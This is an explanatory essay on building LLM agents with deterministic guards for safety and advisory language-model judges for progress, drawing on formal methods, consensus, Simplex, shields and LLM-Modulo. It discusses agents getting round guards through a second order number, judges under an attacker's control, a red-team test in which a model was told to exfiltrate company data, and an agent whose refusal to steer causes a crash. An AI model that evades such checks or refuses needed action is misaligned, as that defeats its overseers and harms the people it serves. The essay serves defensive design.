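# Separating safety from liveness in LLM agents: deterministic guards and language-model judges

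## What are safety and liveness, and what is the proposed split?

Safety and liveness are two kinds of requirement on a running program. A safety property requires that a bad event never happens, and a liveness property requires that a good event eventually happens. Computer scientists have used the distinction since the 1970s, mostly to prove things about programs in which several processes run at once. More recently, people who build software around large language models (LLMs) have applied it to the problem of deciding which of a model's actions should go ahead, because their models issue refunds, send email and edit files, and sometimes do so wrongly. One proposal is to have ordinary deterministic code make that decision and to use a second language model to explain failures and get stuck work moving again. Roughly, the code handles safety and the second model helps with liveness.

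An LLM agent is a language model that works in steps by calling tools. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's parts as a backbone model, a set of tools, and an external environment, such as a database, that the tools can read from or write to. The model receives a task in plain language and proposes a tool call, such as a $50 refund on a particular order. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next call. The sequence of actions and results in one run is called the trace.

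Many rules for agents apply to traces, because calls that look fine one at a time can break a rule together. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a self-driving car's vision software. One tool estimates the camera's motion, another uses the estimate, and the rule requires a validation step in between. In the reported run, every call looked harmless, but the validation never happened.

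A refund agent makes a simpler example. It works for an online marketplace where customers buy from independent merchants. It reads customers' claims, looks up orders, issues refunds and writes to the merchants. The marketplace has three requirements:

- **R1.** Refunds on an order never exceed the amount the customer paid.
- **R2.** Every valid claim is eventually settled.
- **R3.** A customer's medical details never go to the merchant.

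### Bad prefixes and open futures

Lamport (1977) introduced both terms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His safety example was a producer and a consumer that pass messages through a buffer of limited size. The producer must never write to a full buffer, and the consumer must never read from an empty one. Lamport later traced the two concepts to Robert Floyd's 1967 work on single-process programs. Floyd had proved partial correctness (if the program stops, it gives the right answer) and termination (the program does stop). Few multiprocess programs are supposed to stop, so Lamport generalized partial correctness to what a program may do and termination to what it must eventually do.

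These were informal definitions. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact ones. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. A program that stops counts as repeating its final state forever. Write P for the property, σ and β for infinite sequences, α for a finite one, σ[i] for the first i entries of σ, and αβ for α followed by β. Then:

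- P is a **safety property** if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σ[i]β is outside P for every β.
- P is a **liveness property** if, for every finite α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

Every violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point in the trace. The finite part of the trace up to that point is called a bad prefix, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Suppose a customer paid $80, and the agent refunds $50 and then another $40 a day later. A check on single calls would pass both refunds, because each is below $80. But the second refund brings the total to $90, so the trace up to that point is a bad prefix for R1. Even if the customer sends $10 back the next morning, R1 has still been violated, because it contains the word "never".

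By contrast, no finite trace can refute R2. However long a customer has waited on an open claim, the agent could still settle it later. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, sort finite observations into those that guarantee a property, those that refute it, and those that leave it undecided. Every finite trace leaves R2 undecided, because open claims may still be settled and new claims may arrive and go unanswered.

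Real agent runs end. By convention the final state then repeats forever, so a run that stops for good with a valid claim open has violated R2. Li and colleagues do much the same in practice, waiting until the run finishes to judge an obligation that depends on a later step. Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety property. "Every valid claim is settled within 14 days" is a safety property, provided the trace records the date, because a trace that reaches the fifteenth day with the claim still open is a bad prefix. Much of what businesses call getting things done has a deadline, so it is also safety in this technical sense.

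Both kinds of rule turn up together in recent agent work. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, consider an agent that helps a security team and write two of its policies in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

- Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket)))
- Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approval(host, isolation))

The first is a liveness property with the same form as R2. The second is a safety property that requires approval before any machine is taken off the network. The system can check the first only because the agent writes out its whole plan before acting. This lets the checker examine every path through the plan, which it couldn't do with a partial trace.

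### Every requirement divides in two

Most requests mix the two kinds. "Settle every valid claim without refunding more than the customer paid" is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that such mixtures always come apart: every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In symbols,

P = cl(P) ∩ L.

Here cl(P) is the smallest safety property that contains P, which is the set of all sequences with no bad prefix for P. L contains everything in P and everything outside cl(P), so the intersection of cl(P) and L is P. L is also a liveness property, meaning that every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α is in P, that continuation is also in L. If none is, then α is a bad prefix for P, so every continuation of α is outside cl(P) and therefore in L. Amjad and colleagues have since proved the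 theorem again from their own definitions and checked it in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs mechanically.

The theorem means that any requirement on an agent's traces splits into a safety part, whose violations show up at a definite step, and a liveness part, which no finite trace can refute. One proves safety with an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that each step preserves, and liveness with a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever. Code that inspects each action before it runs is close to an invariant argument carried out live, one step at a time. For a language model trying to work out why its last refund failed, there is no obvious shrinking quantity to use in a liveness proof.

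The theorem does not guarantee that the safety part is easy to compute, though for some notations it is. Manolios and Trefler recount that Alpern and Schneider later showed how to build both parts when the requirement is given as a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences. There is no such construction for a requirement written in English.

The safety part can also be stricter than the rule a designer would write. Suppose the customer who paid $80 has a valid claim for all of it, and the agent first sends her $30 as an apology for the slow reply. R1 still holds, since 30 is less than 80, but the agent can no longer settle the claim in full without breaking it. The $30 payment therefore already completes a bad prefix for R1 and R2 together, though code that checks only R1 would allow it. He and colleagues warn about this kind of problem, in which earlier actions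 can leave an agent in a state from which it cannot recover.

### Safety in the ordinary sense

Some things people ordinarily call safety are not safety properties in the technical sense, and many safety properties have nothing to do with danger. Alpern and Schneider's examples include serving requests in the order they arrive, and Li and colleagues include a rule that the vision software must sample video at six frames per second. Alpern and Schneider also list freedom from deadlock as a safety property, although it sounds like a demand for progress.

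A failure of liveness can also harm people. A customer who needs her $80 for the rent suffers if the agent never pays, even though R1 and R3 hold throughout. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes an AI agent that causes an accident by refusing to steer as the car approaches an obstacle at high speed. The collision is a bad prefix in the technical sense, but blocking the agent's actions does not prevent it.

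Usage in the agent literature is also loose. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a safety property as any temporal-logic formula that a plan should satisfy. The open-ticket rule would also be a safety property under that definition. Alpern and Schneider's narrower definition is the useful one here because the proposed design depends on the difference between safety and liveness.

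In the narrow sense, an agent that does nothing satisfies R1 and R3. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, make the same point about their own control system for coding agents: if it rejected every request, it would prevent every invalid step but be useless. The main theorem in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) has the same limit. It guarantees that each step ends either in a secure new state or in a deadlock that leaves the environment unchanged, so a run made up entirely of deadlocks satisfies it. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026), which covers agents that move assets between public ledgers, classes the lack of a route for a transfer as a liveness failure and leaves it outside its safety analysis.

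### The guard and the judge

A guard is deterministic code outside the model that accepts or rejects a proposed action or output. It can be simple, as in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), where the guards are small Python functions that check a tool call's arguments and the state of the database. A guard for R1 would add the proposed refund to the refunds already made on the order and compare the total with the payment. To be useful, a guard also needs complete mediation, meaning that every consequential action passes through it. If the agent can reach the payment system by another path, it can issue refunds without this check.

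A judge is a language model asked to assess an action, an output or a trace and to explain its assessment. Judges can deal with questions that code cannot, such as whether a message violates R3. Like R1, R3 is a safety property, since nobody can unsend a message. A note asking the merchant to collect a parcel after Thursday, "when she is home from the ward", names no illness or drug but reveals that the customer is in hospital. A list of forbidden words would miss that note, and might well stop a harmless one about a diabetes cookbook that arrived torn.

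*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a very similar pair of rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. Code can check a daily cap on transfers, while a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients depends on a judge that will sometimes be wrong. Whether a rule concerns safety or liveness is therefore a separate question from whether code can check it, though the two are easy to confuse. R1 and R3 belong to the same category, safety or liveness, but code can check only one of them.

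Any check can be wrong in two ways. A false accept passes something wrong or unsafe, and a false reject stops something right and safe. Ray measures both for judges, as the share of real violations the judge misses and the share of compliant actions it flags. Guards also make both errors when compared with what their developers intended, not just with what they wrote. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) notes that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness". For example, a guard for R1 that doesn't count store credit will accept refunds it should stop, every time.

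In the proposed design, the agent proposes an action and the guard tests it. The action runs only if the guard accepts it. Otherwise, the judge reads the proposal, the guard's reason for rejecting it, and the trace so far, then writes an explanation and perhaps a suggestion for the agent's next attempt. The cycle repeats until the guard accepts an action or the agent exhausts its retry budget, the declared maximum number of attempts. If the budget runs out, the run stops or goes to a person. The judge only advises the agent, and its verdict does not affect whether an action runs.

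No single author seems to have originated this pattern. In *Managing the Stochastic*, Thompson (2025) tells practitioners that they are probably using it already. Thompson's guards return feedback along with a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a deterministic check wherever one exists and a model judge only for the rest. Nguyen's *VerAct* separates a neural component that proposes actions from a symbolic one that verifies them.

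Others stop short of the full split or reject it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, calls for demoting the judge to an adviser, yet he still requires a change to pass both the judge and the mechanical checks. His judge is therefore a veto judge, which can reject what the guard accepted but cannot accept what the guard rejected. Afoud and Wu deliberately make every verdict binding, including the judge's, arguing that an agent may ignore advice.

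The advisory version is appealing because a short induction suggests that its safety does not depend on the judge. Suppose the trace so far contains no bad prefix. When the agent proposes something, either the guard rejects it and nothing happens, or the guard accepts it and, if the guard is right, the trace still contains no bad prefix. So the whole run is safe. This holds even if the judge is mistaken or under an attacker's control, because its text changes which proposals the agent makes next, and the guard tests those like any others. A wrong judge should therefore waste time, through failed attempts and claims settled late or never, without making the run unsafe.

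That claim needs testing, and it depends mostly on the condition "if the guard is right". The rule the code tests may differ from the intended rule, and retries can then make the difference matter. Suppose the guard for R1 tracks refunds by order number, and an exchange gives the same purchase a second number. After ten explanations of why its refund failed, an agent may well try the second number, and a judge trying to help might even suggest it. R3 has a different problem. If no code can recognise a medical detail and the judge's verdict is not binding, nothing in the system enforces R3. The induction also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. That is true of withholding an excessive refund but plainly false for the car approaching the obstacle, and for an unpaid claim it depends on how badly the customer needs the money.

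## Which older systems are built on the same split?

Computer scientists used arguments like this induction long before LLM agents existed. They let an untrusted program do difficult work and had a smaller, trusted program decide what took effect. Proof checkers work this way, and so do some database protocols, industrial controllers and learning systems. These designs handle safety in much the same way, but they differ in what restarts work after the untrusted part fails.

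### Proof checkers

Proof assistants such as Isabelle separate finding a proof, which can take years, from checking one written out in full, which is mechanical. Each has a small core program, called a kernel, that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from a fixed set of rules. People can look for the steps by hand, with search software or with a language model. A bad search wastes time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel or its rules are faulty.

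Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, used the same idea to run machine code from untrusted sources. The code's recipient publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each. The code's author attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. Both use the same procedure to turn the program into a logical formula, called a verification condition, that is true only if the program complies. Proving the formula may be hard, but the recipient only has to check the proof, and can then run the program as often as needed with no further checks.

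If an attacker alters the program or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail. If the altered pair still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy and is safe to run. The recipient therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the code, and has to trust only the proof checker and the policy.

The policy still has to contain the right requirements. Necula's main example is a hand-optimized routine that adds up the numbers in a list. Its policy requires the routine to read only valid memory and to return an integer. A routine that always returned zero would meet that policy too. The proof shows only that the code meets the written policy, so the system would not detect a difference between that policy and the intended one.

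Certifying algorithms apply this split to single answers. An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*. A certifying program also returns a witness *w*, evidence that *y* is correct for *x*, and a simple checker accepts or rejects the triple (*x*, *y*, *w*). *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) starts with the problem of deciding whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes can be colored with two colors so that no edge joins two nodes of the same color. The witness is such a coloring if the answer is yes, and a closed loop with an odd number of edges if it is no, because colors would have to alternate around the loop and would clash where it closes. The checker can verify either witness by going through the edges.

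When the checker rejects, either the answer or the witness is wrong, and the user discards the answer in both cases. A correct answer with a wrong witness is therefore falsely rejected. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but they describe finding a good witness for a new problem as an art.

A proof or witness goes to the checker, which can verify it, whereas an LLM judge's explanation goes to the agent and the guard never reads it. This hardly matters for R1, since the guard can add up the refunds without help. A witness would be very useful for R3, but it is hard to imagine what the agent could attach to a message to prove to a simple program that no merchant will learn anything medical from the message.

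Proof checking also does little to help someone who is stuck on a proof. In an earlier paper on proof-carrying code, Necula and Lee named generating the proofs as the main practical difficulty. An advisory judge would be most useful at this step, where it could read the failed attempt and suggest what to try next.

### Consensus and unreliable failure detectors

In the consensus problem, several computers have to settle on one value, such as whether to commit or abort a database transaction, even though some of them may crash. The safety requirement, called agreement, is that no two computers decide differently. The liveness requirement, called termination, is that every computer that keeps working eventually decides.

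Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic consensus protocol can guarantee both safety and liveness in an asynchronous system if even one process might crash. In such a system, messages can take arbitrarily long and there are no synchronized clocks, so a process that receives no messages from another cannot determine whether the other has crashed or is just slow.

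Their proof follows bivalent states, from which either decision is still possible. They show that any candidate protocol has a bivalent starting state. From there, an unlucky order of events can always lead to another bivalent state, even if the next pending message has to arrive along the way. Repeating this produces an endless run in which every message arrives but no process decides. A protocol can still guarantee agreement if it gives up the guarantee of termination.

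Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, got around the theorem by giving each process a failure detector, a module that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. The list can be wrong, and can go on being wrong forever. Their best-known algorithm works in rounds, with a different process as coordinator each time. With five servers, each holding a current estimate of the decision and the number of the round in which it adopted that estimate, a round goes as follows:

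1. Every server sends its estimate and round number to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator waits for three of these, picks the estimate with the latest round number, and sends it to everyone as a proposal.
3. Each server waits until it receives the proposal or its detector suspects the coordinator. If the proposal arrives, the server adopts it and replies yes. Otherwise it keeps its old estimate and replies no.
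4. The coordinator waits for three replies. If all three are yes, it tells everyone to decide on the proposed value.

Suppose servers A, B and C adopt "commit" in round 1, while D and E wrongly suspect the coordinator and keep "abort". The next coordinator needs estimates from three of the five servers, which must include at least one of A, B and C. That server's estimate has the later round number, so the coordinator has to propose "commit" again, and by induction every later coordinator does too. The detector's mistakes can't change this, because a suspicion only makes a server stop waiting. It doesn't supply a value or let a coordinator proceed with fewer than three replies.

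Progress does depend on the detector. Servers must eventually suspect any coordinator that has crashed, or they will wait for it forever. There must also be a working server that nobody suspects after some point. When that server next becomes coordinator, its round succeeds if a majority of the servers are working. If the detector never becomes that accurate, the servers may go from round to round without deciding, but they will not reach conflicting decisions. In Chandra and Toueg's words, the application "may lose liveness but not safety". Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors* describe the algorithm as impractical but similar in many ways to Paxos and Raft, which real systems use.

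This protection comes from how the algorithm uses the detector, and other algorithms lack it. Chandra and Toueg present another one that tolerates any number of crashes, but its proof of agreement assumes that some working process is never suspected. If every process suspected all the others from the start, none would wait for the others, and each would decide on its own value. They also describe Isis, an earlier system that forced a process to crash once others wrongly suspected it. Isis treated the detector's output as final, so an error crashed a healthy process. A veto judge's output is also final, but its errors block legitimate actions. An advisory judge is closer to the detector in the rotating algorithm.

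There is a fairly good reason to assume that a failure detector, which acts as the judge in these systems, will eventually be right. Each server regularly sends a message to show that it is running, and the others suspect that it has crashed if they receive nothing for a set time. If a late message then arrives, they drop the suspicion and wait longer next time. In many practical systems delays don't grow without limit, so the waiting time eventually becomes long enough. The detector only has to stay accurate long enough for the servers to decide. This argument relies on an assumption about real networks, and Chandra and Toueg point out that no algorithm could provide such a detector in a fully asynchronous system.

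The method works because a late message exposes the mistake, and waiting longer is always a correction in the right direction. A judge's mistakes are also exposed, since the guard will reject the next attempt if the advice was bad. But the judge has no obvious equivalent of waiting longer. It may replace one wrong diagnosis with another, or go back to its original advice after five attempts. Whether a judge will eventually help therefore has to be measured for a particular model and task.

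Fischer and colleagues suggested a weaker goal, termination with probability 1. An agent would reach it if every attempt had at least some fixed chance of success, whatever had happened before. A model that keeps repeating the same mistake doesn't meet that condition.

Consensus theory is also much more exact about how much help a protocol needs. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg, in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, worked out the least information about crashes that any detector must provide. It is hard to see how to state a similar theorem for explanations in English. The processes in these protocols can crash but otherwise follow their instructions, whereas an LLM agent may propose anything, so the guard has to handle less reliable behavior than Chandra and Toueg's algorithm does.

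### A trusted backup

Suppose a company has a fast, complicated sorting program that nobody has verified, and a slow, simple one that someone has proved correct. It can run the fast program on a copy of the data and check that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, it runs the slow one on the original. The combined system always returns a correctly sorted list, however bad the fast program is.

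The Simplex architecture, which Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, is built on this split. The University of Illinois' slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* show the general pattern of a complex, high-performance subsystem, a simple and highly reliable fallback, and logic that checks safety and switches between them. In a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) says the combination keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of the other.

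A physical system has to switch to its backup early. If a car needs 40 meters to stop, it will hit a wall even if the backup takes control 10 meters away. The check must therefore test whether the backup could still recover after the next action, as well as whether anything bad has already happened. The refund agent made a similar mistake when it gave the $30 apology, which left no permitted way to settle the claim in full.

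Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, built something close to Simplex around language models. Their tasks include running a battery and deciding which power stations to operate. The untrusted model drafts several actions at once, and a trusted verifier simulates the draft and cuts it off at the first action that breaks a constraint. The system then looks for the longest remaining draft that satisfies

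g + V̂(s′) ≤ V̂(s) + τ|V̂(s)|.

Here g is the draft's cost, V̂(s) and V̂(s′) are the estimated costs of finishing the task from the states before and after the draft, and τ is a tolerance. If no draft qualifies, a trusted solver chooses the next action.

The estimate V̂ can come from a neural network because an error in it can raise the cost but cannot let through an action that breaks a constraint. In the battery task, a model with 12 billion parameters broke constraints in 98% of runs when Zhou and colleagues executed its drafts directly, but caused no violations with the verifier and solver in place. They also tested an attacker that knew the whole system and planned each step to cause violations. There were again no violations, but the solver chose every action, so the system gained no speed. With a more useful model, on the power-station task, the system ran 2.96 times as fast as calling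 the solver at every step, at 2.1% higher cost.

The guarantee assumes that the solver can return a permitted action from every state the system reaches. So the solver can already do the whole job, and the language model only makes it faster. The LLM design has no such component. When the agent fails, the judge meant to help it recover is another language model, which isn't guaranteed to succeed. For refunds, the closest equivalent to a trusted backup is probably the person who takes over when the retry budget runs out. A fixed routine could pay the simplest claims, but the marketplace wouldn't need an agent if the routine could settle all of them.

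### Shields

A traffic-light controller has no time for retries, because the lights must show something at every moment. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses one as the main example for its shields, which are small circuits attached to designs too complicated to verify. The controller manages a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have a green light at the same time, both must have a red light when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before the green light passes from one road to the other. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and immediately corrects any output that would break a rule. It cannot halt the system, as an execution monitor does, or hold outputs back until it knows more.

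Bloem and colleagues also want the shield to interfere as little as possible, since the design may have good features that the rules don't mention. For example, keeping both lights red forever would satisfy all three rules but let no one cross. When a violation becomes unavoidable, their shield may depart from the design's output for at most *k* steps in a row. If another violation occurs during that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its changes.

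*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. One version gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. Another lets the learner choose and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one.

The paper shows how such a shield looks ahead, using the example of a water tank that must stay below 100 liters. An open valve lets in up to 2 liters a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 liters before it can be closed, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 liters, even though the tank is still below its limit.

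To find such limits automatically, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. The system picks actions and the environment picks what happens next, within the limits of a simplified model. An algorithm computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the system can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does. In state *g*, after observation *l*, the shield allows the actions

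{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ gives the next state. From every state in W at least one action leads back into W, so the shield never runs out of safe actions. A simple guard has no such guarantee and can reject everything the agent could possibly do.

The result holds only while the environment matches its model. If a faulty pipe delivered 3 liters a second, opening the valve at 93 liters could add 9 liters and flood the tank. The construction deliberately counts any departure from the model as a win for the system, so the proof gives no guarantee after one occurs.

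Recent work has made these models easier to produce. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates one automatically from a grid-world game and computes the shield before training starts. In one game, the computation finds the lowest achievable probability of ever stepping into lava, and the user sets the maximum risk the shield should allow. A shield that allows some risk does not guarantee that the agent will never step into lava.

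Shields divide the work much as the LLM design does. The shield enforces safety, and the learning algorithm learns to do the task well. But the learner receives very little information about why a choice was unsafe. After an unsafe choice, it may receive a penalty or just the reward for the action that replaced it. If it receives the replacement's reward, it may never learn to avoid the unsafe choice. Under either scheme, the shield has to stay on after training.

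Ray groups guards for LLM agents with shields, but notes that shields rely on conditions that code can check and on a finite model of the environment. Tool calls can contain any text or amount. An LLM agent's actions are also harder to replace. A traffic light has only a few possible outputs, and a red light on both roads is nearly always acceptable for a moment. An email to an angry merchant has no equally neutral substitute, so it makes more sense for a guard to reject the email and let the agent write another.

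### LLM-Modulo

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) brought the split to language models in a general form. Earlier systems, including FunSearch and AlphaGeometry, had already paired a language model with an external checker on particular problems. In LLM-Modulo, a language model drafts a plan and a group of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether every action is possible when its turn comes or whether a travel plan stays within budget. Soft critics assess qualities such as style and fit with the user's preferences, and can be language models. A plan is valid once all the hard critics accept it.

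Soft critics therefore act as advisory judges, though under a different name. A controller collects the criticism, sometimes with an LLM's help, and turns it into the next prompt. The feedback can be a bare "try again", one error, a full list of errors, or a suggested repair. When the model seems stuck, the controller can also steer it toward a different kind of plan. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of this inner loop, partly because a person who keeps prompting may supply the answer without noticing.

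The paper divides responsibility in the same way as Chandra and Toueg's algorithm. Soundness, meaning that every plan returned is correct, comes from the hard critics. Completeness, meaning that the system finds a plan when one exists, depends on the language model's ability to propose it. In tests with a plan validator called VAL as the critic, the system solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks, within 15 rounds of feedback, and 70% in a logistics domain. When the experimenters disguised the names of the actions and objects in Blocks World, it solved only about 10%, but every plan it returned had still passed VAL.

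These figures, like the claim in the title, describe models from 2024 or earlier. Current models plan much better, but the case for external checks doesn't depend on models being weak. Kambhampati and colleagues report that in one of the older experiments, GPT-4 did worse on graph-coloring problems when it criticized its own solutions, because it failed to recognize correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones. If its criticism had been only advisory, code would have accepted the first correct coloring and ended the run.

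LLM-Modulo's task is easier than that of a guard for a working agent, because it checks a whole plan before any step is executed. Fifteen rejected plans waste only time and computing. A refund agent may have already paid out money before its next proposal fails, and feedback cannot recover it. Some later systems still check the complete plan, as Nikolaou and colleagues do for a security agent. Zhou and colleagues check short drafts and execute them as they go.

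The hard critics also depend on a correct description of the domain. VAL guarantees a plan only relative to its model of what each action does, and Kambhampati and colleagues encourage designers to draft such models with an LLM's help. They want an expert to check the draft, which is sensible because the critics normally check plans for errors but may not reveal errors in their own models.

| System | Trusted | Not trusted | If the untrusted part errs | Main difference from the LLM design |
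|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | Checker and safety policy | Whatever finds the proof or answer | The checker rejects it | The checker verifies the proof, while a guard ignores the judge's text |
| Consensus | Protocol and the servers running it | Failure detector | Servers may never decide, but never disagree | Longer timeouts can make a detector accurate; a judge has no similar correction |
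| Simplex | Safety check, switch and backup | High-performance controller | The backup takes over | Recovery comes from a trusted component |
| Shields | Shield, rules and model of the environment | Controller or learner | The shield removes or replaces the action | A safe action is always available, and nobody explains the error |
| LLM-Modulo | Hard critics and their models | Language model and soft critics | The plan goes back for another attempt | Nothing runs until the whole plan passes |

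## What can a deterministic guard enforce, and on what assumptions?

LLM-Modulo's critics check a whole plan before any of it is executed. A guard for a working agent has to decide on each action with only the trace so far, so it cannot enforce some requirements at all. Security researchers worked out most of these limits in the 2000s while studying programs that monitor other programs. The limits carry over to agents, along with several assumptions that an agent can easily violate.

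### Monitors that can only stop a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied execution monitors, which read a program's actions one at a time and stop the program when the next action would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

Suppose a monitor enforces a property P, meaning that it stops every run outside P and never interferes with a run in P. Take any run σ outside P. The monitor must stop σ at some point, say on reading the last action of the prefix σ[i]. It would also stop every other run that starts with σ[i], because it would have read the same actions. None of those runs can be in P, since the monitor never stops a run in P, so σ[i] is a bad prefix. Every run outside P therefore has a bad prefix, which makes P a safety property.

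R2 is therefore out of reach, because the agent may still settle a claim that has been open for a year.

There are also safety properties that a deterministic guard cannot enforce. "Never start a script that would eventually delete the order records" is a safety property, because the violation happens when the agent starts such a script. But no program can determine, for every possible script, whether it would eventually delete the records. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) therefore considered what a monitor can compute as well as what it can observe. A guard could refuse every script it cannot analyze, but it would then refuse many harmless ones.

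Basin and colleagues (2012) distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A 14-day deadline turns R2 into a safety property, which makes violations easy to detect, but a guard can't prevent them because it can't stop the fifteenth day from arriving.

A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that depends on comparing several runs. *Enforceable Security Policies* gives information flow as an example. Suppose the refund agent asks a merchant to collect a parcel after Thursday. The merchant can infer a good deal about the customer's health if the agent sends such notes only about customers in hospital, but little if it sends them about all sorts of customers. R3 is a safety property as long as it forbids particular messages. "The merchant can infer nothing about a customer's health" is a stronger requirement, and a single trace is not enough to determine whether the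 agent meets it.

A guard can enforce a stricter rule in place of one it cannot check. In an experiment in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, a session that had read confidential data could never connect to the public internet again, a safety property that code can check. The experimenters told a model, Kimi K2.5, to get data out of a company network despite this rule. Over 12 rounds, it read the data but failed to send it out, and then it stopped trying. The same rule would be too strict for the refund agent, because after reading one claim that mentioned an illness, it could no longer write to any merchant.

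### Suppressing and inserting actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the monitor more powers. An edit automaton can stop the program, suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action of its own. The journal version, *Edit automata* (2005), works out which policies each kind of automaton can enforce.

With these powers, a monitor can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. One example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. When the program tries to pay, the monitor suppresses the payment and remembers it. If the program later confirms, the monitor inserts the payment and then lets the confirmation through. If the program never confirms, the payment is never made, so the actions that take effect satisfy the rule in both cases.

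The same method works for what Ligatti and his coauthors later called renewal properties, under which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. The automaton holds actions back until the run so far is acceptable, then releases them and starts again.

Holding back a payment until a later confirmation works only if the program can continue without the payment. An LLM agent often can't, because it reads the result of each call before choosing the next one. A guard that holds back a refund has to report either a false success or a delay. If it reports success, the agent might tell the customer that her money is on its way. If it reports a delay, the agent might never reach the confirmation that would release the refund.

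### What a guard can enforce before each action

Ray analyzes a guard that has to decide on each action before it takes effect and cannot take it back afterwards. The guard can allow the action, block it or substitute another. Ray asks for two things:

- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never contain a bad prefix.
- **Transparency:** if all the agent's proposals together comply with the rule, the guard lets every one of them through unchanged.

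A guard can trivially be sound by blocking everything, or transparent by allowing everything. Ray's theorem is that, for any rule that at least one trace satisfies, a guard with both properties exists if and only if the rule is a safety property and the guard's code can determine whether a finite trace contains a bad prefix.

If its code can recognize bad prefixes, a guard can enforce a safety property by blocking exactly the actions that would complete one. No guard can be both sound and transparent for a rule that is not a safety property. Some trace *x* breaks such a rule even though every finite prefix of *x* could still be completed acceptably. If the agent proposes the actions of *x* in order, transparency requires the guard to allow each one, because the proposals up to that point match the beginning of some acceptable trace. The guard therefore allows all of *x*, so it is not sound.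 Ray shows that the same limit applies to guards that make random choices.

Under the payment rule, the guard must act on a proposed payment before it is clear whether the agent will confirm. If the guard blocks the payment and the agent would have confirmed, it has interfered with an acceptable run. Substituting a different action has the same problem. If the guard allows the payment and the agent never confirms, the guard can't recover the money. The edit automaton avoided this choice only because it could delay the payment.

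Designers can often replace such a rule with one that a guard can enforce. For many purposes, the safety property "no payment without an earlier confirmation" is just as good. Designers can also provide a single tool that pays and confirms together, so that trusted code carries out the obligation. A system that checks the agent's plan in advance, as Soteria does, has more information than Ray's guard.

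The theorem allows each proposal to depend on everything that has taken effect so far, so it covers an agent that changes its approach after advice from a judge. It also makes the induction in the first section precise. It assumes that the guard receives correct answers to any question about meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data. Ray treats judges that make mistakes separately, so this theorem does not protect R3.

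### A counter for refunds

For R1, the guard needs only one counter per order, recording how much the agent has refunded. On an order for which the customer paid $80, it decides as follows:

| Proposed refund | Already refunded | Total if accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | $50 | Accept |
| $40 | $50 | $90 | Reject |
| $30 | $50 | $80 | Accept |
| $1 | $80 | $81 | Reject |

The rejected $40 refund leaves the counter at $50, because the guard counts only refunds that take effect. The guard also has to reject negative amounts, since a "refund" of −$20 would lower the counter and allow another $20 in refunds.

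Such a guard takes little compute to run. Ray's daily cap on transfers needs a counter for each recipient, and the time to find the right one grows only with the logarithm of the number stored, so a marketplace with millions of orders could use it.

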